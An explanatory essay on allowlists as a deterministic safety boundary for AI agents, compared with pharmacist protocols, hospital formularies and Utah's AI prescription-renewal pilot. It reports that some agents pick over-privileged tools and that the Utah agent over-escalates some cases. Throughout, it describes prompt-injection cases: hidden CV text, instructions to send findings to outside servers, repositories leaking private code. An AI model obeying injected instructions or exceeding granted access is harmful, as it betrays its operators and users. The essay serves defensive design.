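# Whitelisted action spaces as a safety boundary for AI agents

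## What is a permission list for an AI agent, and what does it guarantee?

A permission list for an AI agent names the actions the agent may take, and software outside the agent refuses everything else. Programmers also call it a whitelist or an allowlist. The idea is decades older than AI agents. Hospitals use a closely related list, called a formulary, which names the drugs they approve and sets conditions on their use.

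A language model on its own only produces text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that software allows to call tools repeatedly in a loop. A developer writes functions, such as one that searches a mailbox, and gives the model a description of each. In the cycle described in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), the model emits a structured request, the host program executes it, and the result goes back to the model, where it may influence the next request. Each request, or tool call, consists of a function's name and its arguments, which are the values the function will use. For an email, the arguments are the address and the text.

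A customer-support agent at an online shop might have a permission list with four entries: read a ticket (a customer's written complaint), look up a customer record, send an email, and refund up to $50. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the ticket, finds the order in the customer's record, requests a refund of $32 and emails an apology. If it had requested a refund of $80 or tried to delete the customer's record, the enforcement point, which is the code between the model and the shop's systems, would have blocked the request.

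A ticket may not come from an honest customer, and most of the worry about agents stems from this risk. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. Programmers fixed a similar flaw in databases by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts text from everything in its prompt, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully cure the problem. The article recommends assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access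 to the agent's tools, and constraining the system's actions with deterministic safeguards that do not rely on a language model. A permission list is one such safeguard.

### The guarantee

Let A be the set of all actions the agent could request, where an action is a function name together with all its arguments. Refunds of $32 and $33 on the same order are therefore different members of A. The permission list defines a subset W of A. Four entries can cover an enormous number of actions, since the email entry alone covers every address and every text. When the model requests an action, the enforcement point checks whether it is in W. If so, the action runs; otherwise, the model gets a refusal and nothing else happens.

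Let a₁, a₂, …, aₙ be the actions that actually ran, however long the agent worked. Each of them passed the test, so each is in W. This proof doesn't depend on any fact about the model, so the result holds whether the model is competent, confused, following an attacker's ticket, or deliberately working against its operator.

In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) prove a richer version and check its core theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language. Their example is an agent that a security firm sends to look for holes in a client's website. The agent may make only two kinds of read request, only to addresses under the client's domain, and no more than 10,000 requests in total. One page redirects the agent to a different company's domain, and the monitor blocks the follow-up request. Another page contains a hidden instruction to send all findings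 to an outside server. The agent tries to comply, but the monitor blocks the request because the server's address is out of scope, without having to detect the injection.

David and colleagues' proof assumes that nobody can tamper with the enforcement point, that it is simple enough to review, and that every effect the agent has on the world passes through it first. If the support agent could also reach the payment system through a general-purpose command line, it could bypass the $50 limit.

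The check also has to happen at a level where the effect of an action is clear. Some agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to write policies about clicks. An entry that permits clicking permits whatever the buttons on the page do. ceLLMate, a research system they describe, instead checks the web requests that the clicks produce.

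### What the guarantee leaves open

Let G be the set of action sequences whose overall result the operator would accept. The list guarantees that every run is a sequence of members of W, but not that every such sequence is in G. People who write a list usually judge each entry separately, which doesn't show whether a sequence of entries is acceptable. For example, twenty refunds of $50 may each be permitted, but they total $1,000, which the operator might not accept. There are also too many sequences to check individually, since four entries and ten steps allow more than a million, even before considering the arguments to each action.

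*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines a run as locally authorized if every action in it passes its own check when the agent takes it. It defines a compositional authorization failure as a locally authorized run, or a pair of such runs, that breaks the policy the user had in mind for the whole task. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives a very simple example. One tool reads files and another sends web requests. Each passes its security check, but an agent with both can post an internal document to an outside server.

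A monitor that remembers earlier actions can partly address this. It can enforce rules about a whole run, such as the limit of 10,000 requests in the website example or a cap on the support agent's total refunds per day. But someone has to think of each rule and write it down, and some policies can't be enforced by any rule about a single run. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose the slots it offers depend on whether a busy hour is an ordinary meeting or a confidential interview. Each message looks proper on its own, and the leak shows only when someone compares two runs that differ only in the reason the user is busy. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will not detect any violation of this kind.

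The plain guarantee above also does not ensure that the agent can complete its tasks, since an empty W satisfies it. Dongol (2026) likewise observes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure by the paper's own criterion, so task completion needs a separate check.

### Why permission rather than prohibition

The classic argument for permission lists comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which proposed eight design principles. Security courses still teach them, and Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reprints the original pages for one course. Four of the eight principles apply directly to agents.

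Saltzer and Schroeder state the principle of fail-safe defaults as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion," and trace it to E. Glaser in 1965. The opposite design is a deny list, which enumerates forbidden actions and allows everything else. They object to deny lists because of what happens when someone forgets an entry. An omission from a permission list makes the system refuse a legitimate action, and someone complains, whereas an omission from a deny list allows a harmful action that may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose the shop's programmers add a function that exports the whole customer database. Under a deny list, the support agent could call it until somebody forbade it, but under a permission list the agent couldn't call it unless somebody added it to the list.

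This argument covers forgotten entries but not entries that are too generous. If someone types $500 instead of $50, no honest customer will complain. Saltzer and Schroeder give the general form of this problem as their reason for another principle, economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Normal use doesn't exercise improper access paths, so people have to find them by reading the design line by line, and they can only do that if it is short.

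Complete mediation requires that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority," so one check at the start of a session is not enough. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of reusing earlier check results to save time, since the authority may have changed. For an agent, the enforcement point must examine each tool call, with its arguments, at the time of the call.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." This mainly limits the damage from an accident or an error. The support agent's list has no entry for deleting records because its job doesn't require it.

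Together, these give most of the case for permission lists. A manager at the shop can read four entries in a minute and say whether they are right, which nobody can do with a language model. The list also doesn't depend on what the model is trying to do, which matters because attackers can change that. But the case depends on the list being good. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system that enforces written rules on tool calls, argues that explicit rules are better than hidden decision logic, but that enforcement is still only as good as the policy.

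### Sandboxes, approval prompts and instructions

Several other controls do related work, and people often run them together with permission lists.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems a running program can reach, whereas a permission list limits which actions an agent can take. If the support agent can reach the payment system from inside its sandbox, the sandbox alone will not stop a $5,000 refund. The two work well together, particularly for agents that type commands into a terminal, where it is hard to tell what a command will do from its text. *Tether* (2026) presents a monitor that lets such a command run against a temporary layer of the file system. The monitor commits the changes and forwards the network requests only if the policy permits everything the agent has done so far.

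With an approval prompt, a person decides each case. People often say yes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reports one vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. It also matters exactly what the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, a user, Alice, approves a reply to an email, and the system treats this as permission to send the next message, whatever its content. Before her reply goes out, an injected instruction sends her private data to the attacker. This uses up her approval, so her own reply is never sent. If Alice instead approves the exact text of the message, the injected call can send only that text.

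An instruction in the prompt is a sentence such as "never refund more than $50", which the model reads along with everything else. Models have become much better at following such instructions under attack. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan they succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when the attack came directly through chat, and 3.77% of the time when it was hidden in content that an agent processed. The second figure is the relevant one for a support desk, where the attack would arrive in a ticket.

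These rates are low, but they are not guarantees. Christodorescu and colleagues write that a rule developers train into a model holds with some probability, which depends on the inputs, and that a monitor that is right 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to find. Anyone can open a ticket, and can open another if the first one fails. An email agent with written rules in its prompt had withstood 6,000 attempts to break it, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) still advised against relying on such a defence where an injection could do irreversible damage. Commercial products commonly use a second language model to review the agent's proposed actions. It may catch things no list would catch, but an attacker can try to manipulate that model too.

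### Least privilege when the task is a sentence

Least privilege is easier to state for agents than to apply. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs, and others can check the declaration by analysing the code. With an agent, as Christodorescu and colleagues put it, there is no app or app developer, only a task in natural language that may change from one minute to the next. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to access that page and write in its comment box, and nothing else. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then it has also read the page, which may contain an injection, so whatever works out the new permissions from the agent's context may be relying on text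 written by an attacker.

In practice, people grant broad permissions and leave them in place. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub through a common type of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. Attackers have reportedly exploited such excess permissions by planting instructions in a public repository, which led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A narrower token would have prevented the attack, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access. Agents also can't be relied on to choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. In a test of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful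 tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, conclude that fixed, hand-written policies quickly become inadequate for work like this. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, sees an opportunity to set permissions for each task automatically. Nobody could work out separate permissions for every task a human employee does, but an agent's tasks arrive as text that a program can read. Noyan trained a small classifier to predict from a task description which of 15 permissions the task requires. Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the severity-weighted exposure that comes with granting every permission, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%.

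That second number somewhat overstates the classifier's performance, because it also counts permissions that the classifier removed by mistake. In 21% of the test tasks, the classifier withheld something the task needed, more than double the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use. In 23%, it granted something unnecessary. It will also grant too much if an attacker has tampered with the task description. Computed lists therefore look promising but are not yet reliable enough to use unattended.

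The support agent is a fairly easy case by comparison, because its tickets are similar and a fixed permission list fits the job reasonably well. Even so, the agent doesn't need permission to issue refunds when a customer asks about opening hours.

### Three weaknesses

The support agent's list can be short, correct and perfectly enforced, and still let harm through in three ways.

The first is combinations of permitted actions. The agent is allowed to look up customer records and send emails, so it can email one customer's record to another customer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents within rules, finds that most existing systems verify that single actions are safe, but none reliably extends this to whole tasks at scale.

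The guarantee also doesn't cover exceptions. For example, a customer's $80 lamp arrives broken, and the agent can't refund $80, so it passes the case to a supervisor, who allows the payment. This is sensible, but the payment is outside the permission list W, so its safety depends entirely on how carefully the supervisor, or the system acting as one, reviews the request.

Finally, lists grow over time. Someone raises the limit to $100 after the tenth broken lamp, and someone else adds an entry for changing delivery addresses. A list can also come to permit more without being edited, as when a programmer lets the email function attach files. The same proof holds for each new W.

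## How do hospitals and pharmacists run lists of permitted drugs?

Medicine has two arrangements built around lists like the support agent's. One is the collaborative drug therapy protocol, a written agreement that lets a pharmacist start, change or stop certain drugs on a physician's authority. The other is the hospital formulary, a list of drugs chosen by a committee. The protocol is closer to a permission list, because it limits what one person may do on another's behalf. The formulary is more useful for seeing how an institution decides what belongs on a list.

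### A pharmacist's protocol in Alabama

A pharmacist who thinks a patient's dose is too low normally has to contact the prescriber and wait. Under a protocol, the pharmacist can change the dose and tell the prescriber afterwards. Snyder, Earl and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Drug Therapy Management*, trace these protocols to the 1960s and note that most American states now allow them, though states differ over what the pharmacist may do.

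The Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *Collaborative Pharmacy Practice* sets out how a physician in the state can delegate care to a pharmacist. The two sign an agreement, which takes effect only once the state's medical and pharmacy boards have both approved it. Each patient also signs a consent form. The physician can delegate only care that falls within their own routine practice, and the pharmacist can accept only what a pharmacist's licence, training and experience cover.

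For most conditions, the physician must have diagnosed the patient, examined them within the past twelve months and written a plan of care. An agreement that lets the pharmacist change or stop drugs must state this and list the prescription drugs or drug classes concerned. The rules call this list a formulary as well. The agreement can also allow the pharmacist to order laboratory tests directly related to the drug therapy. No agreement may cover prescribing controlled substances, the legal category that includes opioids and many sedatives.

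The two boards issue a standard protocol and a standard formulary. If a physician and pharmacist want anything beyond these, their request goes to a joint committee of two people from each board. The committee considers the applicants' training and disciplinary records, the evidence for the proposed use of the drug, and whether that use creates an undue risk to patients. It only advises, and both boards must approve the agreement. The Alabama State Board of Pharmacy's *November 2025 Alabama State Newsletter* (2025) announced two newly approved agreements. One lets a clinic start patients on HIV-prevention drugs and manage sexually transmitted infections. The other lets a community pharmacy offer "test-to-treat", in which a pharmacist tests for an illness and treats it in the same visit.

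The Alabama Board of Medical Examiners and Alabama Board of Pharmacy's *Collaborative Practice Agreement Submission* (2024) is a separate protocol for test-to-treat, covering strep throat and influenza. The physician doesn't have to examine these patients first. Since January 2024, they also don't have to be the physician's own patients, according to the Alabama State Board of Pharmacy's *February 2025 Alabama State Newsletter* (2025).

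Suppose a parent brings in a five-year-old with a sore throat and a fever. The pharmacist checks for anything that rules the child out, such as kidney disease, a weakened immune system, a history of rheumatic fever or a temperature above 103°F, and does a rapid strep test. If the test is negative, the pharmacist refers the child for a throat culture. If it is positive, the pharmacist weighs the child and can dispense amoxicillin at 25 mg per kilogram twice daily for ten days, up to 500 mg a dose. An 18 kg child would get 450 mg each time. A child who develops a rash from penicillin gets cephalexin instead, and the protocol names three more drugs for children who can't safely take either.

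The pharmacist phones the family within 24 to 48 hours and refers the child to a doctor if the child is much worse, hasn't improved or has had a bad reaction to the drug. If the family has a regular doctor, that doctor gets a summary within 24 hours. The collaborating physician must also contact the family within five days of the first day of treatment.

Every quarter, the physician must review the records of at least 25% of the patients treated under the agreement, falling to 10% after two years, plus every adverse outcome. Signing a patient's record does not count as a review. The physician can override the pharmacist's decisions, and each must tell the other about changes to a patient's drugs within 24 hours. For test-to-treat, a physician may work with at most three pharmacists. The physician and pharmacist must renew the agreement at least every two years. If either breaks its terms,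 the boards can end the agreement, impose a fine or take disciplinary action against that person's licence.

Other protocols are much looser. The American College of Clinical Pharmacy's *Clinical Pharmacist Collaborative Practice Agreement Template* (2025) notes that some states require the agreement to list every drug and dose, while others don't require it to specify drugs at all. Its standard wording lets pharmacists use professional judgement to depart from treatment guidelines, but requires them to contact the physician directly in certain cases, such as after a critical laboratory result, a serious drug reaction or an undiagnosed symptom.

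How much a protocol allows seems to depend heavily on trust. Snyder and colleagues visited or interviewed three American sites in 2012, all in states whose laws allowed broad agreements. A rural pharmacy in Iowa used its agreements only to give vaccines and to substitute drugs, for instance to suit a patient's insurance. Its pharmacists could not change a dose based on a laboratory result. At a health centre in Arizona, pharmacists managed about 800 patients, mostly with diabetes, under protocols that deliberately gave them a lot of freedom. Physicians at all three sites reported that colleagues had hesitated to hand over control of drug treatment, but that the distrust faded with experience.

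### A drug's path onto the formulary and off it

Alabama's rules exempt pharmacists who work for hospitals. Hospitals have their own lists, called formularies. In the 1960s these were typically just lists of the drugs the pharmacy stocked, but they now also include policies on how to use each drug. The professional body for American hospital pharmacists sets out the procedure for running a formulary in its current guidelines, *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021). The pharmacy and therapeutics committee is the committee responsible for the formulary.

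A physician who wants the hospital to stock a new intravenous antibiotic has to complete the request without the manufacturer's involvement and disclose any financial ties to drug companies. A pharmacist then typically writes a review of the evidence in a standard format, citing a source for each factual claim and clearly labelling any opinion. Randomised trials and analyses that pool several trials count most. The guidelines advise "the utmost caution" with dossiers from the manufacturer.

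The review also covers cost and practical risks, such as whether the drug's name looks or sounds like another drug's. If the antibiotic is as safe and effective as one the hospital already has, the guidelines recommend comparing total costs, including the cost of giving the drug and monitoring the patient.

The committee, which usually includes physicians, pharmacists, nurses and administrators, then votes. Some hospitals keep people with conflicts of interest off the committee, and others let them speak but not vote. The committee's decision may not be final. At UCSF Health, a Californian hospital system, the committee makes recommendations to an executive medical board, according to the *UCSF Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter*.

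The committee can approve the antibiotic, refuse it, or approve it with restrictions, such as requiring patients to meet set criteria or allowing the drug only on wards with the right equipment and staff. It might well require infection specialists to approve each use, because overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that endanger other patients. Each prescription can be reasonable by itself while the total does harm, as with the support agent's twenty refunds of $50.

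Someone then has to build the decision into the electronic health record, where physicians order drugs. The record system can show restrictions when a physician places an order and block some orders outright, so it is the closest thing the hospital has to an enforcement point. Hospitals can also substitute drugs, which a plain permission list can't do. If a physician orders an unlisted drug, the pharmacist may be able to supply a listed one with a similar effect, under rules the committee has approved in advance. Hospitals also need exceptions for patients whom no listed drug suits.

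Ciccarello and colleagues recommend evaluating how the hospital uses a new drug 6 to 12 months after adding it, especially if misuse or side effects are likely. The committee also reviews whole classes of drugs at regular intervals. For the antibiotic, the committee compares it with every similar drug, listed or not, using new research and possibly the hospital's own data on use and outcomes. It may then remove the antibiotic because another drug does the same job, or change its restrictions. A serious new safety concern can trigger a faster review.

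### What happens to patients

There is fairly good evidence that patients do well when pharmacists prescribe. The evidence on rare harms is weaker.

The main source is a 2016 review by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covered 46 studies of nurses and pharmacists who prescribe, of which only 20 were about pharmacists, according to Pharmacy Daily. *Clinical pharmacist prescriber in primary care in Slovenia* (Stuhec, Kovacic and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. After twelve months, these prescribers' patients had blood pressure 5.31 mmHg lower on average than patients receiving standard care (12 studies, 4,229 participants, moderate-certainty evidence). A measure of their long-term blood sugar was 0.62 percentage points lower (6 studies, 775 participants, high-certainty evidence).

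Adverse events were about equally common in both groups. However, NIHR's *Nurses and pharmacists can prescribe as effectively as doctors*, a summary from Britain's public funder of health research, cautions that information on them was limited. A prescriber can improve patients' average blood pressure and still cause a serious reaction in one patient in several thousand, which these studies might not detect.

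Results for "pharmacist prescribing" also cover pharmacists with very different powers. In the United Kingdom, pharmacists with extra training can prescribe independently, while in the United States they need a collaborative agreement. *Effectiveness and safety of pharmacist prescribing* (Teahan, Sharp and colleagues, 2026), a newer systematic review, included only studies that clearly stated what authority the pharmacists had.

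Stuhec and colleagues' own study is closer to the Alabama arrangement. In Slovenia, 23 family doctors referred patients with established diagnoses to clinical pharmacists, who worked under ten protocols for conditions such as high cholesterol, high blood pressure and depression. Each protocol set a target and specified what the pharmacist could do. For diabetes, they could start, adjust or stop drugs, but only oral ones, and for asthma, they could only adjust existing treatment. A doctor had to sign every prescription before a pharmacy could dispense it.

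Over six months, the pharmacists wrote 264 prescriptions for 119 patients. The share of prescriptions that followed treatment guidelines rose from 29.8% to 90.9%, and the share that met the clinical target rose from 6.4% to 70.8%. Patients' ratings of their own health rose from 63.6 to 71.4 out of 100.

These improvements are large, but the study had no control group. The doctors mostly referred patients whose treatment was missing or not working, and some of these patients would probably have improved anyway. The study's planned outcomes also did not include adverse events. The closest measure was drug interactions, where one drug changes the effect of another. Major interactions fell from 132 to 100. Combinations that patients should never take fell from 16 to 9, but this second change was not statistically significant.

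The doctors accepted 91.3% of the prescriptions, close to the 93% approval rate for one coding agent's permission prompts. A high approval rate can mean that reviewers are careless or that the requests are good, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The Slovenian doctors may not have been careless, since they already had a working relationship with the pharmacists and the system required a reason for each refusal. In 10 of the 22 refusals, the reason was that the patient didn't want the drug.

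A bigger gap in this evidence, for anyone who wants to learn about lists, is that the main results don't compare pharmacists who have a list with similar pharmacists who don't. They compare different prescribers, or the same patients before and after, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from the list and how much from the pharmacist's skill and attention.

### A protocol beside an agent's entry

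The table compares Alabama's strep protocol with the support agent's refund entry. The refund entry is deliberately simple, but many real entries for agents contain little more than a function and a limit.

| | Strep throat protocol | Refund entry |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | Symptoms, a positive rapid test, age 5 or over, no listed exclusion | None; any order qualifies |
| Dose range | Amoxicillin by weight, up to 500 mg twice daily for 10 days; set doses for four alternatives | Up to $50 per refund, with no limit on the number |
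| Monitoring | Phone call within 24 to 48 hours; quarterly review of records | None in the entry |
| Referral rule | Refer if excluded, unstable, worse or not improving | None in the entry; software refuses anything over $50 |
| Expiry | Renewal at least every two years | None |
| Named owner | A physician and a pharmacist, with licence numbers | None |

Most of the missing items would be easy to add. An entry can have an expiry date, an owner and a daily cap, and the shop could have someone read a sample of the refund tickets each week.

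The indication is harder for software to enforce. In the pharmacy, a patient can exaggerate a sore throat, but that doesn't change the result of the rapid test. The support agent has only the customer's word that the lamp arrived broken. To check this, the shop would need independent evidence, such as a damage report from the delivery company. Without it, the entry has to rely on the agent's judgement or a person's.

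The strep and flu protocols also rely on judgement, and parts of them would fail as software. After a negative strep test, patients over 18 need no throat culture and patients under 18 do, but no rule covers patients who are exactly 18. For the flu drug oseltamivir, a child who weighs exactly 15 kg falls into two dose bands, 30 mg and 45 mg. A pharmacist would quickly settle either case, but an enforcement point could handle them only if someone had settled them in advance.

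### Where the comparison breaks down

The most basic difference is that agents' lists are more strongly enforced than medicine's. The enforcement point blocks the support agent from issuing an $80 refund. A pharmacist working under the strep protocol can reach every drug on the shelves, not just amoxicillin, and stays within the protocol mostly because of training, professional habit and the prospect of losing a licence.

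Medicine has the advantage in choosing among the permitted actions, because pharmacists can use their own judgment. The protocol permits the pharmacist to treat but doesn't oblige them to, and it excludes any patient the pharmacist judges to be unstable. For example, clarithromycin is one of the permitted alternatives for strep throat. The protocol has the pharmacist ask about current medications, but it doesn't list the ones that rule clarithromycin out. Pharmacists know that clarithromycin is dangerous with simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, so they would choose something else for a patient taking it.

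A good language model can also draw on this knowledge and decline a permitted action. It differs from a pharmacist mainly in its vulnerability to prompt injection. A patient's lie about symptoms can mislead a pharmacist, but it doesn't make the pharmacist take orders from the patient, whereas injected text can make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Controlled substances include many of the drugs people are most likely to lie to get, and Alabama excludes them from these agreements. An operator could similarly leave out the actions an attacker would most want, even when they would be useful.

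Liability doesn't carry over well from pharmacists to AI agents either. A pharmacist who breaks the rules can lose their licence, but an agent deciding whether to issue a refund has none to lose. The company can still be liable for what its agent does, which gives it a reason to write a better list.

AI agents can also act much faster than pharmacists. The Slovenian pharmacists wrote 264 prescriptions in six months, and a busy AI support agent could issue that many refunds in a morning. Alabama's review rule is suited to human volumes. If an agent handled 1,000 tickets a day, a 25% sample would be more than 22,000 records a quarter, and a fault could continue for three months before anyone reviewed the records. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once, whereas one pharmacist's misreading of a protocol affects only that pharmacist's patients. However,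 software can log and check every action instead of a sample.

Medicine's good results come from a list of permitted drugs together with a trained professional's judgement, so they don't show that a list alone would make an AI agent safe. Its failures are better evidence about agents. If permitted drugs harm patients even when a pharmacist is watching for trouble, permitted actions will probably do harm when an attacker can steer the agent, unless something else supplies that judgement. A programme in Utah is a more direct test, because it gave a formulary to an AI agent.

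## What happened when an AI agent was given a formulary?

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI agent renew people's prescriptions. The agent belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers a free medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. The agent may renew only the drugs on a list of 192, which is very much like a hospital formulary. The early results look fairly good, but the sample is small. Seven months after launch, doctors were still checking every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, so nobody yet knows how safe the list and the agent would be without that check.

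In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called the programme the first approved in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

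### The list and the limits around it

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) bars Doctronic from using its AI to renew any drug that is missing from Schedule C, the formulary. Despite the document's title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division won't enforce certain professional rules against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the terms.

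Schedule C is a table with 192 rows. Each row names a drug or a fixed combination of drugs, one or two conditions it treats, and a class such as "cardiovascular" or "women's health", but gives no dose. The list includes blood pressure drugs, statins for cholesterol, antidepressants, inhalers, contraceptives and diabetes tablets, as well as over-the-counter products such as ibuprofen and vitamin E.

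Even for drugs on the formulary, the agent may only renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, and only for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the formulary excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Before launch, Doctronic also removed several more drugs on the advice of doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah, who thought them too risky.

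The rule limiting the agent to existing prescriptions may improve safety as much as the list of 192 drugs does. For someone who takes lisinopril for blood pressure and sertraline for depression, the list in effect shrinks to those two drugs, both of which a clinician chose. The agent can't give that person any of the other 190. This is much closer to least privilege than using the same list for everyone, and it doesn't need a classifier to predict what the task requires.

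### From request to renewal

Suppose the patient on lisinopril has run out of refills. They create a free account and prove their identity through an outside verification company. This check also stops them from collecting several refills under different names. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, the dose and the patient's name, and the process ends if it can't match the name to the verified identity.

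Next, the system queries Surescripts, a service that holds records of the prescriptions patients have filled. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The agent then interviews the patient. It confirms how they take the drug and what it is for, and asks whether it is working and if they have noticed side effects. It also asks about allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests they should have had. Checking their other drugs and supplements for interactions is a large job because 192 drugs make 18,336 possible pairs. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy, labeled as coming from an AI system.

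The agent must escalate a case to a doctor if the case exceeds preset complexity thresholds, if information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing problems. The agreement doesn't specify the thresholds. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send back any renewal that worries them. A second language model reviews every conversation.

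The support agent had no independent evidence when a customer reported a broken lamp. Here, the photograph and the pharmacy records show that the prescription exists. But whether the drug still suits the patient depends mostly on what the patient says and on whether the agent asks the right questions, and no list can make that assessment deterministic.

### Three phases of review

Under the agreement, doctors check the agent's work in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases are analyzed quarterly.

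Later accounts mostly match this, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases. Doctors would then review renewals for roughly 100 of those 1,000 patients instead of all of them. The protocol may have changed, since the director of the state's AI office can amend it in writing, or the article may be wrong.

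Even the full version can't detect rare harms. If no patient out of n suffers a serious harm, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate at about 3/n. That is 1.2% for 250 patients and 0.24%, or about one in 400, for all 1,250 patients in the first two phases. Anything much rarer could easily go unseen until the third phase, when doctors would review at most a tenth of the renewals.

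The pilot has moved toward autonomy more slowly than some expected. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper from March, predicted that the pilot would "swiftly" become one of medicine's first large deployments of an autonomous agent. That summer, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare.

### The early data

In May, the state published data from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%.

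A reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommendations, or about 655 of the 720. For the other 65, the doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed those cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. At least one of the two doctors would have renewed in 97% of cases, or about 698. Neither would have approved the remaining 22 or so renewals on the information the agent had gathered.

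The 97% figure is a bit generous. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of the 655 approvals too. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they relied on the information the agent had collected. If the agent never asked about a recent fall in a patient's kidney function, the reviewer may have had no way to know about it.

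Disagreement with a doctor doesn't always mean that the agent was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the agent about as often as they agreed with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page from about three months into the pilot, rates every reported disagreement as "minor-to-moderate risk" or below. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. The office also wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

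The agent's mistakes tended towards caution. Doctors thought 69% of the 280 escalations were appropriate and the other 31%, about 87, were overly cautious. An unnecessary escalation mostly means a delay for the patient. According to Human Progress, the escalated patients got a video or phone appointment with a human clinician.

All these percentages measure the agent's judgement about drugs that the list allows. They don't measure how much harm the list prevented, just as the studies of pharmacists couldn't separate the protocol's effect from the pharmacists' own.

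### Whether a refill is routine

The strongest opposition came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which asked the state in a letter of 20 April to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In Alabama, by contrast, a pharmacist's protocol takes effect only after both the medical and pharmacy boards approve it.

The board's main argument was that "Each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making." The doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this, patients can stay on an outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years. If the board is right, no choice of 192 drugs can make renewals safe, because a list of drugs doesn't include changes in a patient's health. For example, lisinopril is usually safe to continue, but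 it may not be for a patient whose kidney function has worsened.

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the agent assesses side effects, interactions, allergies and effectiveness in every phase. It also objected to the letter, which 11 of the board's 14 members had signed outside a public meeting.

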